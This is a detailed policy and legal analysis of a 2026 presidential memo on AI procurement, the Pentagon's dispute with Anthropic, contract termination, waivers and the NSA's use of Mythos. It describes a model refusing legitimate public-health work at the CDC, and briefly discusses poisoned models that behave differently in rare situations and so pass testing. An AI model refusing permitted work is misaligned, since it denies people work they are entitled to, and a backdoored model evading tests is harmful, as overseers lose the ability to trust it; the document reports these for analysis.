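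All of this comes from Anthropic's own executives, but the Pentagon used these systems every day and had a strong incentive to correct any false description of them. Michael had also mentioned an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious or unintended intrusions. The government never claimed that the audit had found any, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

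The evidence is weaker on poisoned models. Testers learn how a model responds to the prompts they try, so a model trained to behave differently in some rare situation could still pass. Anthropic offered evidence that the existing tests would catch such tampering, and the judge relied partly on the government's failure to rebut it. That was a reasonable way to decide a lawsuit, but it doesn't prove that the tests would catch all tampering. The judge also noted that many defense suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, so the problem isn't unique to Anthropic.

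The D.C. Circuit majority gave much more weight to what Anthropic does before delivery. It described how the company stops Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and trains it to follow a constitution, a set of principles meant to give the model a consistent character. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's conclusion that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized.

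The two courts reached different legal conclusions, but their descriptions of the technology are compatible. Anthropic has a great deal of influence over a Claude Gov model before delivery and no control over it afterward.

### How a limit can arise by accident

Ordinary Claude's refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 are an example of a limit that nobody seems to have intended. One plausible explanation is that public health staff have to ask about dangerous diseases, and a model trained not to help with biological weapons may mistake their questions for dangerous ones.

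Anthropic's fix took time. In its contract emails with the Pentagon, which began in December 2025, the company still described the issue as "almost resolved".

An accidental refusal stops a user's work just as a deliberate one does, and the clause has no test of intent. The Pentagon's side has a fair point here, since an agency that depends on a model needs to know what the model will refuse, whatever the supplier's motives.

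The incident also shows a problem with reading the clause too strictly. A supplier barred from modifying anything could not have fixed the refusals. Anthropic could help the agency only because it could still change how Claude worked for that customer or offer something more suitable.

### Five ways a supplier can limit use

The table applies the clause to five ways a supplier can limit what a customer does with a model. The middle column draws mainly on the undisputed facts in the California case. The last column is analysis based on the clause's wording, which agencies may read differently.

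| Way of limiting use | Did Anthropic have it on Claude Gov? | Does the clause plainly apply? (analysis) |
|---|---|---|
| A contract term that forbids certain uses | Yes. It had the two restrictions, but could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. | Unclear. The answer depends on whether a contractual right is a "capability" to "prevent use". |
| Refusals trained into the model | Probably some. Claude Gov accepts classified work that ordinary Claude may refuse, but Anthropic still decides how to train it. | Not to refusals that the agency knew about when it accepted the model. Yes, if the supplier secretly adds them to a replacement. |
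| A monitoring filter | Only in a weak form. A monitor records risk scores but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. | Yes, if the supplier controls the filter and it can block prompts. No, if it only keeps records. |
| Control of cloud access | No. Anthropic cannot shut down a model after delivering it. | Yes. A supplier that cuts off access prevents use. |
| Withholding the next version | Yes. Anthropic could decline to supply a new model. | Probably not. The system already in use keeps working. |

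The clause applies most plainly to control of cloud access and to filters that can block prompts. Anthropic had neither on Claude Gov, so if Trump's drafters had that system in mind, they mostly banned powers Anthropic did not have.

The ban matters more for models that suppliers run themselves. *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on June 13, eight days after Trump signed the memo, that Anthropic would disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers. Anthropic did this because the government had imposed export controls on the models, not because it objected to how anyone was using them. The episode shows that a company controlling access to its models can turn them off for everyone at once. A supplier that shuts down a model to obey one part of the government may also be taking it away from another part that never approved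 the shutdown.

A supplier might gain more influence in the long run by withholding its next model than by being able to disable a deployed one. Models improve quickly, so a military stuck with last year's would be at a disadvantage, and Trump wants agencies to have the newest ones "without delay". But the clause covers systems that people already depend on, and it would be hard to argue that a working model is "degraded" because a better one exists. The clause also doesn't oblige a company to keep selling new models. Hegseth would have needed something like the Defense Production Act to compel those sales.

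### Whether a contract term can "prevent use"

The most important question about the clause is whether it applies to contract terms like the two restrictions. If it does, agencies must remove such terms wherever troops or intelligence officers depend on the model. Otherwise, a company could keep both restrictions and still comply fully.

The ordinary meaning of the words favors Anthropic. Disabling, degrading and modifying are all things that someone does to a system, and "prevent use" reads most naturally as another such action. The clause also applies to adversaries, who have no contracts with the Pentagon and would have to block a system by technical means. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy on Claude Gov, and it is hard to say that a company has the capability to prevent uses it cannot see or stop.

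Nguyen reaches a similar result by separating the question of who controls a deployed system from the question of what it may lawfully do. He thinks the clause gives the government control but leaves open who decides the limits on lawful use. On that reading, a company may not keep the ability to disable or alter a deployed system, but it may still ask the government to promise not to use the system in certain ways.

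There is a serious argument that "prevent use" also covers contract terms. If it covered only technical interference, it would add little to "disable". The drafters also named contract clauses as a way to remove a supplier's capability, which makes more sense if a capability can be partly legal. A contract term can stop an operation without technical interference, because officials are supposed to honor the government's contracts, and a commander whose lawyers say a use is forbidden may well give it up. Michael made much the same argument in his assessment, writing that restrictive terms would give Anthropic "an operational veto".

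Some outside summaries assume the broader reading. Crowell described the memo as ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies "that wish to limit how the government uses their products". The unsigned introduction to Nguyen and Horowitz likewise refers to companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. Neither explains how the memo's wording supports that reading, which may instead come from the history of the dispute.

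The narrower reading is better. It still gives "prevent use" a separate meaning, which is cutting off accounts or access, because a supplier can do that while the system itself still works. Michael's "veto" was also weak in practice. If the Pentagon had broken its promise on Claude Gov, Anthropic might never have found out, and the model would have kept running. The same contract term would be much stronger for a model that Anthropic hosted, because the company could enforce it by closing the account. The danger that the clause describes comes mostly from control over access. An agency could remove that danger without changing the usage policy, either by running the model on its own systems or by requiring the supplier to continue service while a court settled any disagreement.

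Agencies may still adopt the broader reading, even though the narrower one is better. They will write the contracts, and the memo gives companies no right to challenge an agency's interpretation of it in court. The Pentagon already wants usage restrictions removed from its contracts, so its lawyers have a strong reason to choose the broader reading.

### Safety fixes that cannot wait

Suppliers sometimes have good reasons to change a system quickly. A company might discover that its model can be tricked into revealing secrets, or that it misreads a certain kind of image. With an ordinary commercial service, the company might tighten a filter that afternoon and tell customers later. If the military depended on the model and the fix was material, the clause would require the company to get approval first.

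There is a good case for making the supplier wait for approval before it changes a system. Fixing one fault can cause another, and a new filter might start refusing prompts that an analyst needs in the middle of an operation. The people relying on the system can judge better than the supplier whether it is a bad time for a change. But waiting can be dangerous if the fault is, and the memo sets no deadline for an answer and makes no exception for emergencies. The memo does define "AI incident response", which includes repairing a system after it malfunctions or comes under attack, but none of its orders use the term. The unused definition suggests that the drafters considered emergencies at some point.

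The clause would change little for Claude Gov. Anthropic could never fix it quickly, because it already had to train a replacement and wait for the Pentagon to test and approve it. The larger obstacle is that Anthropic depends on the Pentagon to tell it about faults, since the separation that prevents it from interfering with Claude also prevents it from seeing failures.

The clause still lets a supplier that finds a serious flaw warn the agency and ask it to stop using the model, and the agency can switch the system off itself. How well that works depends on how quickly someone with the authority to act reads the warning. Each contract could name an official who can approve urgent changes at any hour, and list minor security fixes that the supplier may make without asking. The memo's orders for baseline security practices and standard testing methods, both due on October 3, gave officials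 an obvious place to set such rules for every agency.

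## When agencies must end a company's contracts

Under section 3(b) of Trump's memo, the termination provision, senior officials "shall direct" the end of contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2, including the no-disable clause. They must do so unless an agency head grants a waiver. But the provision's most important terms are undefined, and ordinary procurement law limits how an agency can carry out the order.

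### The elements of the test

Hegseth is responsible for the Pentagon's systems, the director of national intelligence for those of the intelligence agencies, and the heads of other agencies for any national security systems they run. This division comes from a 2014 information security law. In that law, the Pentagon and intelligence categories cover systems with information whose loss or exposure would have a debilitating effect on the agency's mission, including systems that contractors operate. The provision therefore doesn't cover a civilian agency that uses a chatbot to draft letters to the public.

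The 2014 law divides responsibility for protecting information but doesn't give anyone the power to cancel contracts, so officials have to rely on the termination rights they already have. It is also unclear how many contracts they must end. The memo assigns officials by system, which suggests that they must end only contracts connected with those systems, but the order to end contracts refers broadly to "contracts with companies". A Pentagon official could read that as covering everything the company sells to the department.

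One incident is not enough to meet the test, because the company must have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct. Officials otherwise have a lot of discretion, since the memo does not specify how many incidents are required or over what period. It also does not specify whether conduct before June 5, 2026 or conduct toward other customers counts. The conduct does not have to breach a contract, so a company could lose its contracts even if it delivered everything it promised.

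The conduct must also conflict with section 2, which is hard to apply to companies because Trump addressed it to agencies. A company can hardly violate an instruction for the Pentagon to adopt AI faster. It could act against the no-disable clause by keeping the power to shut a system off, or against the assurance standards by supplying models that users cannot steer or control. Section 2 also bans censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance. Those bans seem to limit what agencies do, but *Harden It or Ship It?*, a guide for contractors from the law firm Ward & Berry, recommends treating them as "live termination risks".

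Under the surveillance ban, a company that repeatedly helped an agency spy on Americans unlawfully could lose its contracts, while a company that refused to help would be acting in line with section 2. This gives Anthropic only a partial defense of its surveillance restriction, because the restriction also covers some legal surveillance.

The provision also covers contracts on which an offending company is a subcontractor. This matters for AI because Claude Gov reached the Pentagon through other companies' platforms. But an agency has no contract with a subcontractor, so it cannot end the subcontract directly. It would have to get the main contractor to replace the subcontractor, or end all or part of the main contractor's contract, in which case the main contractor would lose business because of its supplier's behavior.

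Officials must act "to the maximum extent permissible by law", which means they must use all the power they already have but gain no new power. An agency still cannot properly declare a company in default if the company has performed its contract, and it cannot cancel a contract in bad faith. The First Amendment also limits how far the government may punish a company for its speech.

### Termination for convenience and for default

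Trump let officials choose between two kinds of termination, which have very different consequences for the company.

Termination for convenience lets the government end a contract because it no longer wants the work. Nearly all federal contracts allow it. It applies "when the contractor has done nothing wrong" (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025), and the agency only has to decide that ending the contract serves the government's interest. The government pays for the work done so far and for reasonable costs of winding down, but not for the profit the company expected from the rest of the contract. In 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the Trump administration had cancelled about 83 percent of US foreign aid contracts.

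An agency can terminate a contract for default when the contractor has failed, or is expected to fail, to perform substantially as the contract requires, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). In contracts for commercial products and services, the equivalent is called termination for cause. The government generally pays only for work it has accepted, and it can charge the company for the extra cost of buying a replacement. The agency also reports the default to a database that other agencies check before awarding contracts. The law firm Pillsbury has warned contractors that defaults cost the government less than terminations for convenience, and that some agencies are examining performance more strictly as a result.

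A company can contest either kind of termination by filing a claim with the contracting officer, the official who manages the contract, and then appealing to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims. In a termination for default, the government has to prove that the company failed to perform. If it can't, the law typically treats the termination as one for convenience, so the company gets more money but not its contract back. To overturn a termination for convenience, the company has to prove bad faith or an abuse of discretion, and few succeed.

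A default does not always end a company's relationship with the Pentagon. In 1991 the Pentagon terminated General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas for default on the A-12, a carrier-based stealth aircraft, and the legal fight lasted until a settlement in 2014. Trope notes in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that the Pentagon usually still considers bids from large contractors favorably after a default. The memo may make that harder because it requires officials to judge the company's overall conduct instead of its work on one contract.

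Termination for convenience is the obvious choice for an agency acting under the memo. A company that merely argued over terms has not failed to perform, and an agency that terminates for convenience does not have to prove a pattern. It is a little strange that officials would use a no-fault procedure because they disapproved of the company's conduct. If the company sued, it might cite the memo as evidence that the agency's real aim was punishment.

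A company can also put itself in default by stopping work during a dispute. The standard disputes clause, which Trope discusses in connection with Google's work on Project Maven, requires a contractor to keep working while a disagreement is pending. Thousands of Google employees demanded that the company cancel its Maven contract, which involved identifying objects in drone footage. Google kept working and later declined to seek follow-on contracts, which is much safer than stopping work mid-contract.

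These rules cover ordinary procurement contracts. Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was an "other transaction", a looser kind of agreement that the Pentagon uses for prototypes. The two sides in such an agreement can negotiate their own termination terms.

### Debarment and supply-chain risk designations

Both kinds of termination end a particular contract, while debarment stops a company from winning new contracts anywhere in the executive branch, usually for up to three years. Agencies use debarment for fraud, other serious misconduct or a bad record of performance, and they must give the company notice and a chance to respond. NSPM-11 doesn't order debarment. Section 3(b) doesn't stop an agency from signing a new contract with a company whose old contract it has just ended, but the agency would then have to terminate the new one too or grant a waiver.

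A supply-chain risk designation can affect more of a company's business than the termination provision, because it also limits what other contractors may use in their work for the Pentagon. Officials base a designation on the danger from a supplier's products and a termination on the company's conduct, though Michael's assessment of Anthropic drew on both.

### What the provision lacks

Trump did not define what counts as a pattern, set a standard of evidence, require agencies to warn a company and hear its side, or create an appeal. A company accused of default would still have some protection under its contract. According to Defense Acquisition Magazine, an agency must send a cure notice before terminating a commercial contract for noncompliance other than late delivery. The notice tells the company about the problem so that it can respond. An agency that terminates for convenience doesn't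 have to send one, so the company may never learn which incidents counted against it.

Several summaries make the provision sound broader than it is. Freedberg wrote that it applies to "any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI". Klare described a mandate to terminate "any AI programs with unauthorized corporate provisions", although he quoted the provision's wording earlier in the same article. Neither section 3(b) nor section 2 mentions usage restrictions. A restriction could trigger termination only if it conflicts with a policy in section 2, most plausibly the no-disable clause, and the company's conduct amounts to a repeated pattern. Officials could still apply the provision as broadly as the summaries suggest.

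### Three cases

Whether a particular company meets the test depends heavily on the undefined terms. This analysis is based on the wording, and agencies may interpret it differently.

A company that declines one contract term before signing should not lose its existing contracts, because the agency has no contract to end on that project and one refusal is not a repeated pattern. Section 2 doesn't require companies to accept the "all lawful uses" term. If a company declines it, the agency can buy from someone else, as it could before the memo.

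The risk grows if the company already has other contracts and refuses the same term each time one comes up for renewal, because an official could count each refusal separately. Even then, the agency may have an easier way to end a contract than using the memo. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) described it when discussing a different federal clause, which agencies began putting into new solicitations in April 2026. If a contractor refuses to add that clause to an existing contract, the contracting officer may consider whether the contract still meets the agency's needs, which could lead to termination for convenience.

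A company with Anthropic's record is a harder case. An official could point to its persistence in rejecting the same demand for months, first in private and then in public. The official could also cite the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the D.C. Circuit majority took seriously, and the question about the Venezuela raid.

But most of these incidents are weak evidence. Anthropic was negotiating over one contract change, so its refusals look more like a single position than a series of offenses. It helped fix the problem at the health agency, and section 2 does not forbid asking about a raid. That leaves the two restrictions, which conflict with the no-disable clause only under the broader reading of "prevent use". All of this also happened before Trump signed the memo.

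Default would be even harder to justify, because the Pentagon had agreed to the two restrictions, and a company that declines to change a contract has not failed to perform it. So the text doesn't clearly require agencies to end the contracts of a company with Anthropic's record, which is surprising if the drafters had Anthropic in mind. An agency head who wanted to end them could probably do so for convenience and cite the memo as a reason. But the Pentagon cancelled its own agreement with Anthropic without needing the memo.

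The third case is a subcontractor whose standard terms limit use. In an example from the law firm Baker Botts, a company with 200 employees sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool depends on a larger company's AI model, and the small company had to click to accept the provider's terms, with no chance to negotiate. The example would fit this case if the customer were instead a Pentagon intelligence office and the provider's terms banned some military uses.

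Standard terms alone probably do not amount to a pattern of conduct, although an official could argue that repeating the same limits in every contract is one. The provider's control over access is a bigger problem. If the provider hosts the model and can close the small company's account, it has the kind of power that the no-disable clause forbids and that Anthropic never had over Claude Gov. Having that power may not count as conduct, but repeatedly using it to cut off government users surely would. So a provider that has never argued with the Pentagon could be more exposed than Anthropic.

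The small company would probably suffer first, because the agency's contract is with it. It can't rewrite the provider's terms, so it would have to find another model or persuade the agency to seek a waiver. Ward & Berry expect contractors to face more audits and background checks on their suppliers, and more "flow-down" terms, which pass a main contractor's obligations on to its subcontractors.

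If an agency switched to a downloadable, open-weight model, the provider would no longer control its access. Ward & Berry think such models are hard to reconcile with the rule against unapproved changes, because outsiders can modify them. That worry seems overstated, since outsiders who modify their own copies do not change the agency's copy.

### Contract clauses since the memo

Tillipman, the procurement expert, and Nand Mulchandani, a former chief technology officer of the CIA, both thought the wording of contracts would decide the memo's effect. Mulchandani called the Anthropic dispute "a contract issue that got out of hand". He told Freedberg that the memo guides officials who negotiate contracts, "but it depends on the contract you write".

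They are right, particularly about default, because a company cannot default on an obligation that isn't in its contract. If a contract required the supplier to keep a system running, for example, an unauthorized shutdown would be a breach, and the agency could act on that one incident without finding a pattern.

The General Services Administration (GSA) has since written a detailed clause for AI contracts, and its drafts moved away from the Pentagon's position on usage restrictions. In March 2026, soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, GSA was circulating a draft that would have let agencies use a company's AI for "any lawful" purpose, under a license that the company could not revoke. Under the same draft, a model could not have refused a request because of its maker's "discretionary policies", according to Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm. Anthropic could hardly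 have accepted those terms and kept its two restrictions.

On June 17, 12 days after Trump signed NSPM-11, GSA published a much milder version of its AI contract clause. The new version dropped the rule against refusals and limited the license to the purpose and scope of each contract, according to Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) notes that the original had met substantial resistance from industry. The June draft also required written notice and a chance to fix the problem before a termination for cause, which the memo does not require.

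GSA announced the final clause on September 28, and it took effect on October 19, according to the law firm Covington. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can suspend its use of a model at any time. If it terminates a contract for cause, the company is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 percent of the affected order.

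Under the final clause, a company has seven days to tell the government about a material change that makes a model more biased, weakens its safety guardrails or degrades its performance. The no-disable clause is stricter because it requires the government to know about and approve material changes.

The final clause gives the government some control over company policies. It overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms that a customer accepts with a click, according to Wiley's October 13 alert, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An AI provider in the position that Baker Botts described could therefore no longer rely on its standard terms where they conflict with the clause. Most of the clause's obligations also apply to subcontractors that handle government data, and a contractor must report a material violation within 72 hours.

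Tillipman's reaction to the final text was "Hallelujah", as Will (2026) reported in *‘Hallelujah’*. She was mainly pleased that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", a requirement from a 2025 executive order that she considers technically and contractually unworkable. Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, also thought the clause had improved, but still saw "a little bit of room" for officials to coerce a vendor, because companies must make reasonable efforts to have their models prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and an administration could interpret that requirement to suit its politics. The memo's ban on ideological bias carries a similar risk, and it has fewer details to limit how officials interpret it.

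GSA's clause is only indirect evidence of what the Pentagon will put in its own contracts, because GSA began drafting it before Trump signed the memo and it is mainly about protecting government data. Hegseth's January strategy set a July 8 deadline for adding "any lawful use" terms, but as of mid-October the Pentagon did not seem to have published a clause comparable to GSA's. It is also unclear whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies updated their purchasing procedures by October 3, as the memo required.

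No termination under the memo seems to have become public either. Klare discussed the provision in September 2026 and did not report any. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that agencies aren't using the provision, because an agency can end a contract for convenience without citing the memo.

Congress may also have trouble finding out why a company lost a contract. On November 20, Trump ordered federal contractors and subcontractors to notify the White House and the contracting agency immediately when Congress asks about their work with the executive branch, according to Crowell. They must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers privileged. A company that lost a contract under section 3(b) might be unable to show lawmakers the messages that explain the decision.

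## Waivers and the government's continued use of Anthropic's models

An agency head can exempt a company from the termination provision for up to a year. Freedberg linked this exception to Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and exploiting software flaws, because the NSA was using Mythos when Trump signed the memo. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was removing Anthropic's products at the time. No public document seems to confirm that anyone granted a waiver for Mythos.

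### How a waiver works

An agency needs a waiver only if a company meets the test for termination. The agency head, who must otherwise end the company's contracts, may then set up a process for granting exceptions but doesn't have to. The NSA is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, so either Hegseth or the director of national intelligence could plausibly claim the decision. They might decide differently, since Hegseth had publicly accused Anthropic of betrayal.

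The text published by the White House allows an exception where the relationship with the company is "necessary to responsibly steward United States national security". Under a strict reading, an agency could not keep a supplier just because it was cheaper or slightly better than the alternatives. But the standard is vague, and the agency does not have to show that it looked for a substitute.

The memo gives operational imperatives, testing and evaluation, sharing intelligence about threats, and "other mission-critical applications" as examples of grounds for a waiver. The last could cover almost anything an agency considers important. Trying out Mythos would fit easily under testing, but using it to break into foreign networks would have to count as an operational imperative or a mission-critical application.

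Every exception also requires "appropriate risk mitigation measures and enhanced oversight", which the memo does not describe. An agency might run an AI model on an isolated network, limit which systems it can reach and have people check its work.

An agency head who grants a waiver must personally report it in writing to the president's science adviser and national security adviser within 30 days. The advisers therefore learn of the waiver after it takes effect, and the memo gives them no explicit power to reject it. Agencies do not have to publish their waivers or tell Congress about them, so a waiver could run for its full year without anyone outside the government knowing.

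The memo doesn't mention renewing waivers. An agency could argue that the one-year limit applies to each exception, so it can grant a new one when the old one expires. The counterargument is that a series of one-year waivers would make a "limited" exception permanent. The wording favors renewal, because section 3(b) doesn't cap the number of waivers. For each new waiver, though, an agency head would have to decide again that the relationship was necessary and send the White House another report. The question has not come up yet, because even a waiver granted on the day Trump signed the memo could last until June 2027.

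### Mythos at the NSA

Anthropic announced Mythos on April 7, 2026, together with Project Glasswing, its program for using the model in cyber defense. A month earlier, the Pentagon had ordered all of Anthropic's products removed from its systems. "Panic set in," a former official recalled in *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, an August New York Times story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Senior NSA officials argued that flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be far harder to find and patch without Mythos. Another former official said giving up the model would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

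Amodei met White House officials on April 17. Two days later, Axios reported that the NSA was using Mythos, in a story that Freedberg cited. Trump signed the memo almost seven weeks after that report, so the NSA cannot have started using Mythos under one of the memo's waivers.

On the day of the signing, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA. Offensive hacking does not obviously conflict with either of Anthropic's two restrictions, and the Pentagon's contract terms had already allowed it in January. The NSA could therefore use Mythos for offensive hacking without either side giving in on the original dispute.

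The NSA might have a waiver for its use of Anthropic's models after June 5, but it may not need one. A waiver is needed only if an official finds that Anthropic meets the test for termination, and no official seems to have publicly done so. The Pentagon may also have made an exception to its own removal order.

Other agencies also wanted to use Mythos. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026), in *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House*, reported on June 10 that the White House had not said whether or how they could. Days later, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The controls barred foreign citizens, including some of the engineers who had developed Mythos, from using it.

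Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, Trump had promised intelligence officers that their tools would be available when they mattered most. The episode suggests that some of the NSA's access depended on a service that someone else could switch off, which was never true of Claude Gov.

The interruption was short. Moon (2026) reported in *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos for selected organizations in late June. Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* that by July 1 the Commerce Department was preparing to lift the controls on both models.

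### The order to contractors and its reversal

The Pentagon's deadline for removing Anthropic's products moved twice. Hegseth's original six months would have ended on August 27. The March order allowed 180 days, which would have ended on September 2. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, then issued a second order on April 2 that restarted the 180 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new deadline was September 29.

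The two orders were almost identical, but the second omitted the description of Anthropic as "an unacceptable supply chain risk", and Davies did not explain why. The judge in California had temporarily blocked the government's measures against Anthropic in March, so Davies may have wanted an order that did not depend on the finding of supply chain risk.

The Air Force gave its contractors less time. On July 9 its research laboratory told them to report every use of Anthropic's products by August 1 and remove them all by September 1. This was difficult because software companies often build on one another's products, and a contractor may not know that an application it bought relies on Claude. In mid-July the Air Force also warned many of the largest military contractors that they had to remove Anthropic's products from the software they used for weapons and control systems, or risk losing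 all their business with the Pentagon.

Within a month the Air Force told those contractors to "stand by", meaning that for the time being they did not have to remove Anthropic products that connect with Air Force systems and networks. A Pentagon official told the Times that this guidance was temporary and that the order to purge Anthropic across the department was absolute.

The Air Force doesn't seem to have explained the reversal publicly. The best clue is the notice's warning to contractors that the guidance could change again depending on the litigation. Breaking Defense had pointed out in July that if the government lost, a judge could make agencies and contractors undo much of the removal. Waiting made sense, and the judge in California ruled mostly for Anthropic later in August.

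The Times presented the reversal as part of a broader dilemma for Hegseth, who wanted to punish Anthropic without handicapping the military. That may explain some of the hesitation. But the NSA's need for Mythos is a poor explanation for this notice, because the notice concerned products in contractors' inventories and the NSA already had the model.

It is unclear whether the Air Force has since told contractors to resume the removal. On September 25, the D.C. Circuit left one of the two designations in force (ABC News, *Federal appeals court declines to block Pentagon from blacklisting Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

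### Who still uses Anthropic's models

The Pentagon kept using Claude for months after calling it a danger. Fortune (2026) reported that in March the military was still using Anthropic's technology in the war with Iran, where AI was helping to identify potential targets quickly. Much of this work went through Maven, a Palantir system that analyzes intelligence and suggests targets for airstrikes.

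Officials' accounts of the removal differ slightly. In August they told the Times that close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used Claude Gov had switched to other models. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on September 10 Michael put the figure for classified systems at about 90 percent. Michael said Maven had switched months earlier and the rest would follow by the end of September. The officials may have been counting different things.

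On October 5 the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. Prensa Libre published the story in Spanish as *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon's everyday use of Claude seems to have ended more than a month after Hegseth's original deadline. The evidence is limited to officials' statements and press reports because the Pentagon has not published an inventory of its systems.

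In August officials told the Times that the NSA could use versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was testing the military's network defenses and looking for weaknesses in the networks of adversaries such as China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It is unclear whether that access continued after the Pentagon finished removing Anthropic's models. There is also little public information about whether the CIA and other intelligence agencies use the models.

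Civilian agencies appear freer to return to Claude, but it is hard to tell how many have. On September 2, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Axios, "We trust Anthropic." His remark shows a change in attitude, but it was not an order for agencies to buy anything. The next day, Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

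### Whether continued use undermines the risk finding

One interpretation is that officials never really believed Anthropic was dangerous. In March, Michael warned that a rogue developer could "poison the model". If that was a serious fear, the NSA was one of the worst places to introduce a new Anthropic model, because a poisoned Mythos could overlook a flaw in the military's own networks. Anthropic's engineers were also reportedly inside the agency, which would have given the company more access than it ever had to Claude Gov.

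Some officials' comments support this interpretation. In May a Times reporter asked Michael whether Anthropic could do anything to regain the Pentagon's favor, and he answered, "not at the Department of War". A company should in principle be able to fix a technical risk by changing its product or accepting more safeguards. Lutnick explained trusting Anthropic again by saying, "They've done what we asked", and Curi noted that Anthropic had given its co-founder Tom Brown a larger role in dealing with the White House after friction under Amodei. Both suggest that the government's trust depended at least partly on cooperation and personalities.

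The other interpretation is that a product can be too risky for one job and acceptable for another. Commanders using Claude in Maven had to act quickly on its output, whereas an engineer can verify a software flaw reported by Mythos before anyone acts on it. Flaws that Mythos misses are harder to catch, but they do little extra harm if the NSA keeps its other checks. Officials could also have thought that doing without Mythos was more dangerous than using it, especially if adversaries would soon have something similar.

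The slow removal of Claude is weak evidence of bad faith. Removing a model from a targeting system during a war could have caused the same kind of disruption that Michael feared from Anthropic, and both Trump and Hegseth had allowed six months of continued use from the start. The NSA's adoption of Mythos, a new Anthropic model, is stronger evidence because it came after the Pentagon had declared the company an unacceptable threat. Still, the NSA's officials may have disagreed with Michael, so their decision is weaker evidence of whether he was sincere.

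A temporary exception under close supervision would be consistent with the risk finding, but nobody outside the government can check that the NSA's arrangement fits that description. The government has not published an end date or a list of safeguards. Officials called the arrangement "experimental," but the earlier report of offensive operations suggests something closer to ordinary use. If safeguards do make Mythos safe enough for the NSA, the Pentagon would need to explain why similar ones could not have made Claude safe enough for its other work.

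## How AI companies responded

Anthropic does not seem to have commented publicly on NSPM-11, and no statement on it from OpenAI, Google or xAI has been widely reported. The Next Web's report on the signing quoted no AI company. The companies said much more about the dispute itself, mostly between February and May. By the time Trump signed the memo, OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted some version of the "all lawful uses" term that Anthropic had refused.

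### Anthropic since June

Anthropic's position on the two restrictions has not visibly changed. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*, published on February 27, supported every lawful national security use of AI except the two the company had ruled out. Anthropic added that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its mind, according to Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*. The company has since kept fighting the supply-chain risk designation in court.

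Anthropic has cooperated with the government in other areas, and Amodei complied quickly with the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Trump then said in an interview that Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and that he did not see the company as a national security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). He said this two weeks after signing the memo, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its systems as a danger to national security.

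Trump praised Anthropic for obeying an export order unrelated to autonomous weapons or surveillance, so his remark is weak evidence that the company accepts the memo's policies. Anthropic could easily cooperate with the memo by joining one of its voluntary partnerships for protecting AI models from theft, since that would not require the company to give up its restrictions on either use. It is unclear whether Anthropic has joined one.

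### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI reached a deal with the Pentagon on February 27, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The contract lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said it had kept three red lines: the models may not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two nearly match Anthropic's restrictions.

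OpenAI argued that existing law, the contract and its own technology would together enforce those limits. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install them on a drone. OpenAI operates a "safety stack" and kept full discretion over how it works. The stack includes classifiers, which are programs that check for forbidden uses. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances help the government use the models. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke its terms.

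OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier classified agreement, including Anthropic's. It criticized other AI developers for weakening their safeguards and relying mainly on usage policies. That is a fair description of Claude Gov, which had no safeguard that could block a prompt. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

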